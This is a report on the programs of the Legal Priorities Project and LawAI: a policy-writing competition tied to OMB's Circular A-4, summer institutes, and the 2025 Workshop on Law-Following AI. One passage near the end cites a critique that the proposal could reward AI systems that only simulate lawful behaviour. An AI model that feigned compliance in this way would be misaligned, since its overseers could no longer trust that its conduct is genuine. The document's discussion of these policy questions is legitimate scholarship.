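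The choice of α is a value judgement, which Farber regards as an advantage because politicians and the public can see it and argue about it. Phillips-Robins's paper suggests an objection, however. He argues that anyone who limits the precautionary principle to "plausible" threats needs probabilities to decide which threats are plausible. An official using Farber's method has the same problem when choosing the worst case. Farber could answer that a rough judgement of plausibility is much easier for an official to make than a precise estimate of probability.

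He also described Robust Decision Making, a technique from the research organisation RAND. Analysts run computer models under hundreds or thousands of sets of assumptions, look for policies that do well in most of them, and redesign those policies where they fail. For the regulatory text, he borrowed from existing rules on uncertainty in environmental impact statements, because agencies and courts already knew how to apply them. In a summary for the Center for Progressive Reform, a think tank, he wrote that the exact wording mattered less than getting agencies to stop treating deep uncertainty as an afterthought.

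Livermore, the other second-prize winner, thought that better methods would achieve little by themselves. OIRA reviews the regulations that agencies propose, so if no agency proposes one about a risk, nobody has to analyse the costs of doing nothing. He thought government was far more likely to make a catastrophe worse through inaction than through action. He gave three reasons why agencies neglect such risks: often no agency is clearly responsible, as with advanced AI; most of the people at risk live abroad or in the future and cannot vote; and people reason badly about improbable events.

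His remedy was a government-wide "Catastrophic Risk Review" led by OIRA. Each agency would submit a plan for identifying the catastrophic risks within its remit. After public comment, and within 300 days, a working group would recommend new regulations or laws. OIRA had taken similar steps before. Under George W. Bush, it sent agencies letters urging them to act on particular problems, and under Barack Obama it had them review their existing regulations. But Livermore considered OIRA already overstretched, so Congress would have to give it more money and staff.

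### Newcomers and established scholars

LPP thought the competition would draw experts to a subject they would otherwise have left alone. Farber, a law professor at the University of California, Berkeley, is a poor example because he was already interested in the subject. He had proposed an "α-precautionary principle" for extreme and uncertain outcomes a decade earlier, as The Regulatory Review's *The "α-Precautionary Principle"* (2012) reported. His entry, which may have been useful, updated the idea and turned it into advice for OMB.

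Phillips-Robins was much newer to the field, but LPP had already recruited him as a summer fellow. LPP gives the year as 2020 in one account and as 2021 in its report for 2022, where it also says that the fellowship inspired his entry. His success is therefore better evidence of the fellowship's influence than of the prize's. The anonymous judging somewhat reduces the suspicion of favouritism, and LPP says that its staff did not review the submissions.

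Livermore fits the theory best. He was an established law professor who had written with Richard Revesz in 2013 about OIRA and agencies' failure to act, and his entry applied that argument to catastrophic risk. Even so, one paper on a related topic is modest evidence that the prize changed his direction. The Legal Priorities Project hoped to publish a review of the competition, which might have covered the other three winners and what they did next, but it seems not to have done so.

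### The circular after the competition

OMB published its draft revision in April 2023, about eight months after the competition's deadline. In the draft, OMB lowered the discount rate, told agencies to look far enough ahead to capture all the important effects of a regulation, and encouraged them in a footnote to consider whether a catastrophic risk might impose costs on future generations. These changes were close to what LPP had wanted, but they are weak evidence of the competition's influence because Biden had asked for attention to future generations more than a year before the competition.

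LPP had planned to use the entries in its own comments to the government. In June 2023 Winter, Van Ardsale and Frazier (2023), in *LawAI's thoughts on proposed updates to U.S. federal benefit-cost analysis*, welcomed the footnote and asked OMB to go further. They wanted a minimum time frame for every analysis, more guidance on uncertain models and irreversible harm, and an explicit statement that even very unlikely catastrophes count. They also suggested a discount rate of zero for irreversible harm. They argued that people discount money because they can invest it and have more later, and that this reasoning fails for a resource that is permanently lost. They cited LPP's survey of law professors and two of its other working papers but none of the three prize papers, and the comment shows no sign that the competition influenced LPP's advice.

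OMB issued the final circular on 9 November 2023. Febrizio and colleagues found that it set the default discount rate at 2 per cent, up from 1.7 per cent in the draft. At 2 per cent, the expected loss in the earlier example is worth about $138 million today instead of $52 million, so the $60 million regulation passes. A large part of the gain for future generations therefore came from the discount rate, the one subject LPP had discouraged entrants from addressing. LPP does not seem to have reported whether the circular cited or followed any finalist, or whether LPP paid the $10,000.

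Agencies had to apply the new circular to proposed regulations from March 2024 and to other final regulations from January 2025, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*. In January 2025, President Trump ordered OMB to revoke it and bring back the 2003 version, in the White House's *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (2025). OMB did so in February, according to Dudley's *Ensuring Durability and Objectivity in Regulatory Analysis* (2025), so the revision governed proposed regulations for less than a year. LPP had reasonably expected an amendment to last, given the circular's history, but this proved wrong. Agencies would no longer have to follow a prize-winner's text even if OMB had copied it word for word.

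The papers could still be useful if a later administration reopens the question. Cordes, one of eight peer reviewers of the 2023 draft, still thinks the circular needs revising, with some caveats (*Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship*, 2026).

LPP had doubts about the competition well before the repeal. In its report for 2022, it listed the competition among its "issues and mistakes" and wrote that the results might fall short of expectations because of unexplained "timing and coordination difficulties". LPP and LawAI seem not to have held another writing competition. LPP named the research fellowship and a summer institute as the two flagship programs it hoped to run in 2023.

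## Events and networks for lawyers and legal academics

In September 2022 LPP held the Legal Priorities Summer Institute, a one-week course in Oxford for law and policy students and people early in their careers. LPP wanted to reach a larger and less experienced audience than it had through its fellowships and competition. Participants heard talks on catastrophic climate change, lawsuits to limit biological risks, and AI governance from the perspective of the Global South. They also planned their careers with an adviser from 80,000 Hours, an effective altruist careers service. LPP's funding became available only in late April, so it had about four months to find participants and organise the week.

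### Whom the 2022 institute selected

The Legal Priorities Project received 473 applications and admitted 35 people from 18 countries. The advertising had reached its intended audience, since 402 applicants (85 per cent) knew little or nothing about longtermism. But the project admitted only 14 of them (3.5 per cent), compared with 21 of the 71 who knew more (30 per cent). Applicants who knew more were therefore over eight times as likely to get a place.

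LPP did not explain the difference in its report. People who had read about existential risk could probably explain better why they wanted to come, and LPP was looking for "altruistically-minded" students. Nearly half the applicants were undergraduates, and if most newcomers were among them, LPP may simply have preferred older students. It may also have wanted newcomers to spend the week with people who could answer their questions.

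Someone who already knows a little may be more likely to act on a week's teaching, but is also more likely to find another way into the field. For a program meant to reach people with less exposure, the 14 newcomers matter most, and LPP turned away 388 others. LPP also reported that 113 applicants came from the world's top five law schools, but 94 of them were from Oxford, so the figure partly reflects the venue.

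In an anonymous questionnaire right after the week, participants rated their likelihood of recommending the institute to a colleague with similar interests at 9.1 out of 10 on average. Four months later, the Legal Priorities Project (LPP) asked them what good had come of attending and published seven answers. One person had turned down a job at a corporate law firm and was looking for policy work. Another had started a fellowship at LPP. A third had met a few people who might become collaborators.

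The rating shows that people enjoyed the week. The later answers give more evidence about careers, but participants judged the effects themselves, and LPP chose which answers to print and did not report how many people replied. It also had no comparison group, although it could have formed one from the applicants it nearly admitted. LPP listed the lack of follow-up among its mistakes. It did not have enough staff to keep in close touch with participants or other applicants.

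LPP's report for 2022 lists Janna Tay, who had started a working group on law and AI, among the former staff and participants who went on to run their own initiatives. LPP did not say which program she had attended. Tay moved from private practice into research at LawAI, co-wrote its article on law-following AI and is now its research manager.

### Conferences, reading groups and a Slack network

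In June 2022 LPP held a separate event for academics, the Multidisciplinary Forum on Longtermism and the Law in Hamburg, which it organised with Amal Sethi, a former LPP fellow. Sixty-seven people applied, including 25 professors of some rank, and LPP admitted 29 applicants. Some of the contributors then wrote for a symposium on *Verfassungsblog*, an academic website on constitutional law.

Eight months later, participants reported several publications. One group had used comments from the forum to improve a paper on human rights and AI safety, which the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* accepted. One participant had turned two blog posts into full papers. Another, who was finishing a doctorate, had added some ideas to the dissertation's introduction and footnotes but had not fundamentally changed its direction. Participants gave the forum 8.9 out of 10, but LPP thought it had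 covered too many subjects and considered holding future events on narrower questions, such as how the law should regulate catastrophic risks from large language models.

The other efforts were smaller. LPP helped run a workshop at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, where researchers in law, psychology and history discussed how to set priorities across their disciplines. From late 2021, LPP offered students at ITAM, where Winter taught, stipends of about $1,500 to run reading groups for a semester. At least two organisers who had not known about longtermism went on to paid effective altruist work in Latin America. That is a good return on a few thousand dollars, although LPP describes these jobs as work for the movement rather than legal research.

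LPP also invited people interested in law to informal dinners at EA Global, the main series of effective altruism conferences. Between 15 and 40 people came each time, most of whom were attending the conference anyway. LPP's Law & Longtermism Network, a Slack group where members could look for collaborators and hear about research and jobs, was free and open to anyone. It had about 300 members at the end of 2022, but LPP did not report how many were active. LPP paused most of its outreach after September 2022 because it was short of staff.

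### John Bliss's study of the movement

The most detailed study of the people around LPP is *Existential Advocacy* (Bliss, 2024), by John Bliss, a law professor at the University of Denver who began as an outside observer and later joined the group. The study is an ethnography, in which a researcher joins a community and takes systematic notes on how its members behave. Bliss observed 59 online meetings at LPP over five months in 2021 and 2022. Over three years, he also interviewed 53 people at LPP and similar organisations and attended more than 20 conferences and workshops.

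Lawyers usually take up a cause because of their identity or values, or because a community asks for help. Bliss found that LPP's members instead tried to start without a cause, then chose the problem where they could do the most good and worked out the best way to address it. He calls this the "priorities methodology" and considers it new among lawyers who work for social change. Members often spoke in utilitarian terms, but most were unsure about moral theory, and some called themselves "2/3 utilitarian". Some had worked in progressive movements and saw protecting future people as part of the same struggle for equality.

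Bliss thought the method would make it harder for the group to mobilise more lawyers. Members had to be willing to abandon a cause altogether and to use means that had little to do with legal training, which is a lot to ask of a lawyer who has spent years on a specialism. When LPP turned towards AI in 2023, for example, a lawyer who had joined to work on climate change would have had to change subject or leave. Bliss also pointed to a problem of accountability, because future generations, unlike the people other movements claim to represent, cannot say what they want or object to what lawyers do for them.

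Bliss is open about his closeness to the group. He began taking part in its strategic discussions, agrees that existential risk matters, and let members comment on a draft. LPP gave him a one-year residency as a senior research fellow and listed the article among its own papers, and he is now a LawAI affiliate. His university funded the study, and he argues that the group's habit of inviting criticism limits the bias. His choice of interviewees matters more for judging recruitment, because he spoke mainly to people who had already joined the movement, and they cannot fully explain why other lawyers stay away.

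### The events of 2025 and 2026

LawAI held three large events in 2025, all on AI. It counted more than 200 participants and more than 50 experts and moderators.

| Event | Date and place | Applicants | Participants or planned places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal Priorities Summer Institute | September 2022, Oxford | 473 | 35 |
| Forum on Longtermism and the Law | June 2022, Hamburg | 67 | About 30 |
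| Summer Institute on Law and AI | July 2025, Virginia | Unknown | About 80 planned |
| Workshop on Law-Following AI | August 2025, Cambridge | Unknown | More than 40 |
| Cambridge Forum on Law and AI | August 2025, Cambridge | Unknown | About 50 planned |
| Summer School on Law-Following AI | June 2026, Cambridge | Unknown | 10–15 planned |
| Workshop on Law-Following AI | June 2026, Cambridge | Unknown | About 100 planned |
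| Summer Institute on Law and AI | July 2026, Virginia | Unknown | About 90 planned |

The Summer Institute on Law and AI is the nearest successor to the Oxford course, but its content is much closer to ordinary legal practice. The topics in LawAI's 2025 call, *Summer Institute on Law and AI*, include liability, insurance, the regulation of computing power and the role of existing institutions. Participants can also present their own work in short talks. The 2025 speakers included Yoshua Bengio, who won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. Another was Nikita Lalwani, who had worked on semiconductor and AI policy at the White House National Security Council, according to Jenner & Block's *Steven Arango And Nikita Lalwani To Speak At Summer Institute* (2025).

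The 2022 course drew people from 18 countries. LawAI's new Summer Institute is for lawyers, law students and academics in the United States. LawAI offered about 90 places for 2026 and promised to pay for flights, rooms and meals (*Summer Institute on Law and AI 2026*). The Cambridge Forum is the counterpart for Europeans, and in 2025 it focused on how EU law treats the most powerful general-purpose AI models. LawAI says the forum is meant to help participants build careers in legal research, analysis and policymaking (*Cambridge Forum on Law and AI*).

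LawAI welcomes people with any level of knowledge to the American institute. However, its report for 2025 includes application figures only for the fellowships, so outsiders cannot check whether newcomers now have a better chance of admission than in 2022.

### A workshop built around one article

The Workshop on Law-Following AI came closest to the narrower kind of event that LPP had wanted after Hamburg. It dealt with a single proposal, that the law should sometimes require AI agents to refuse to follow illegal orders or use illegal means. O'Keefe announced both the workshop and the article that sets out the proposal in a newsletter post called *Law-Following AI*.

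LawAI's call for participants used some of the article's questions for further research, including which laws an AI agent should follow and how strictly, how it should decide whether an action is likely to be illegal, and when the law should require law-following agents. According to LawAI's *Workshop on Law-Following AI*, presenters received $1,000 each, and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a British public research funder, paid part of the costs. LawAI had planned for about 25 people, but more than 40 came to the workshop at Christ's College, Cambridge, in August 2025.

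Many of them criticised the proposal. Thomas Burri of the University of St. Gallen, for example, worried that treating AI agents as legal actors would draw attention away from the companies that build them. *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter et al., 2026) summarised the discussion nine months later, in May 2026. It lists 32 authors, and Lawfare's PDF of the *Proceedings* (2026) adds a 33rd, Spencer Williams.

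At least 13 of the 32 had ties to LawAI as staff, fellows or affiliates. The other 19 included computer scientists and law professors from several countries, so LawAI persuaded a fair number of outsiders to put their names to a publication about its idea. The authors warn that any of them may disagree with much of the text, so their names do not imply support. Adding one's name to a summary also takes less commitment than writing an article.

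### Perfect enforcement and liability

Jakob Merane of ETH Zurich spoke about what happens when machines enforce a law every time someone breaks it. People often resent this even when they approve of the law. One of his examples was a speed camera in Zurich that the city scrapped after it issued millions in fines. Officials usually enforce rules selectively. If software checked every website for breaches of EU data protection law, rarely used rules could start to have consequences that legislators never intended. An AI agent that refused every illegal act would have a similar effect, because no official could decide that a breach was too trivial to pursue.

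O'Keefe and colleagues accept much of this, but reply that AI agents should probably not obey every law perfectly. Designers would have to decide how strictly an agent follows a given law, and whether it follows the wording or the purpose. This flexibility makes the proposal more practical but weakens one of the main arguments for it, which is that laws passed by elected legislatures are a more legitimate guide for AI than moral principles from outside the law. If companies decide which laws an agent may bend, they regain some of the power the proposal was meant to take from them. Legislators could decide instead, but they might have to do so law by law.

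Other participants thought that existing law might be enough, at least for private companies. An owner who has to pay for the harm an AI agent causes has a reason to choose one that obeys the law. Anat Lior of Drexel University compared this to an employer's responsibility for its employees, and Mihailis Diamantis of the University of Iowa drew on the law of corporate liability. Paul Weitzel of the University of Nebraska added that markets restrain companies.

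Daniel Schwarcz of the University of Minnesota was more sceptical because of insurance. An insured company does not bear the full cost of the harm it causes, so liability makes it more careful only if its insurer can price the risk accurately or get the company to reduce it. Insurers seem to have had little success with this in cybersecurity, and they are only beginning to sell policies specifically for AI. Lior, who has studied these policies, is more hopeful about what insurers can achieve.

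The reply is stronger for AI agents that work for governments. Officials often have legal immunity, the state may pay damages on their behalf, and a president can pardon crimes. Human officials still have reason to fear prison or disgrace, but an AI agent would not by default. Few participants disputed that liability would deter governments' AI agents less than it deters human officials. The question remained open for private companies, and O'Keefe, Winter and their co-authors had also been unsure in their original article whether a legal requirement was justified for them.

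The organisers' article proposes giving AI agents legal duties but no rights. Participants also objected to this, arguing that a court could hardly judge fairly whether an agent had broken the law unless the agent had some rights, such as a right to counsel or to appeal. O'Keefe and colleagues write that this "seems correct" and that future work should establish which rights are necessary.

### Papers and affiliated professors

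Full articles that began at the workshop are harder to find. Diamantis told LawAI that he was leaving with "paper ideas, collaborations, and future research agendas", but most of the participants' own papers that the proceedings cite predate the workshop. Holli Sargeant and colleagues posted a paper on discrimination three days after the workshop, so they must have written most of it beforehand. Henry Thompson's paper on the economics of superintelligence dates from November 2025, but it probably came out of his LawAI fellowship. In December, workshop co-organiser Maas and Tobi Olasunkanmi extended the idea to international treaties.

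Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, warned that the proposal could reward AI systems that only simulate lawful behaviour. This critique appeared a month after the Cambridge workshop, but Hernandez Delgado presented it at a different workshop, so the article it criticised was also drawing criticism independently of LawAI's event. Legal articles can take a year or more to write and publish, so some that began in Cambridge may still be forthcoming.

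Four of the legal academics who took part now hold positions at LawAI. Yonathan Arbel of the University of Alabama, Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas and Lior are research affiliates, and Peter Salib of the University of Houston is a visiting senior fellow. Frazier, a former fellow, was already working with LawAI in 2023, so the workshop did not bring him in. LawAI does not give starting dates, so it is unclear whether the other three joined before or after the workshop. The author list in Lawfare gives Salib's LawAI position but not Arbel's or Lior's. This does not show that Arbel and Lior joined later, because the list also omits Frazier's position, although his connection to LawAI is much older.

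All three were working on AI before the workshop, so LawAI gained experienced colleagues but did not introduce them to the subject. Lior published her comparison with employers in 2020, the year LPP launched, and Arbel co-wrote an article on AI regulation that appeared in 2024. Salib and Simon Goldstein had argued that giving AI systems economic rights could make people safer. Salib and Arbel also direct their own centre, the Center for Law & AI Risk.

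According to LawAI's *Workshop on Law-Following AI 2026*, LawAI planned the second workshop, in June 2026, for about 100 people at Jesus College, Cambridge. It has posted recordings of the talks but not the actual attendance. LawAI also planned a summer school for 10 to 15 students and other early-stage scholars, ending on the day the workshop opened. People could apply for both on the same form, according to LawAI's *Summer School on Law-Following AI*. Beginners could learn the basic ideas in a small group and then, if LawAI also accepted them to the workshop, hear specialists debate those ideas.
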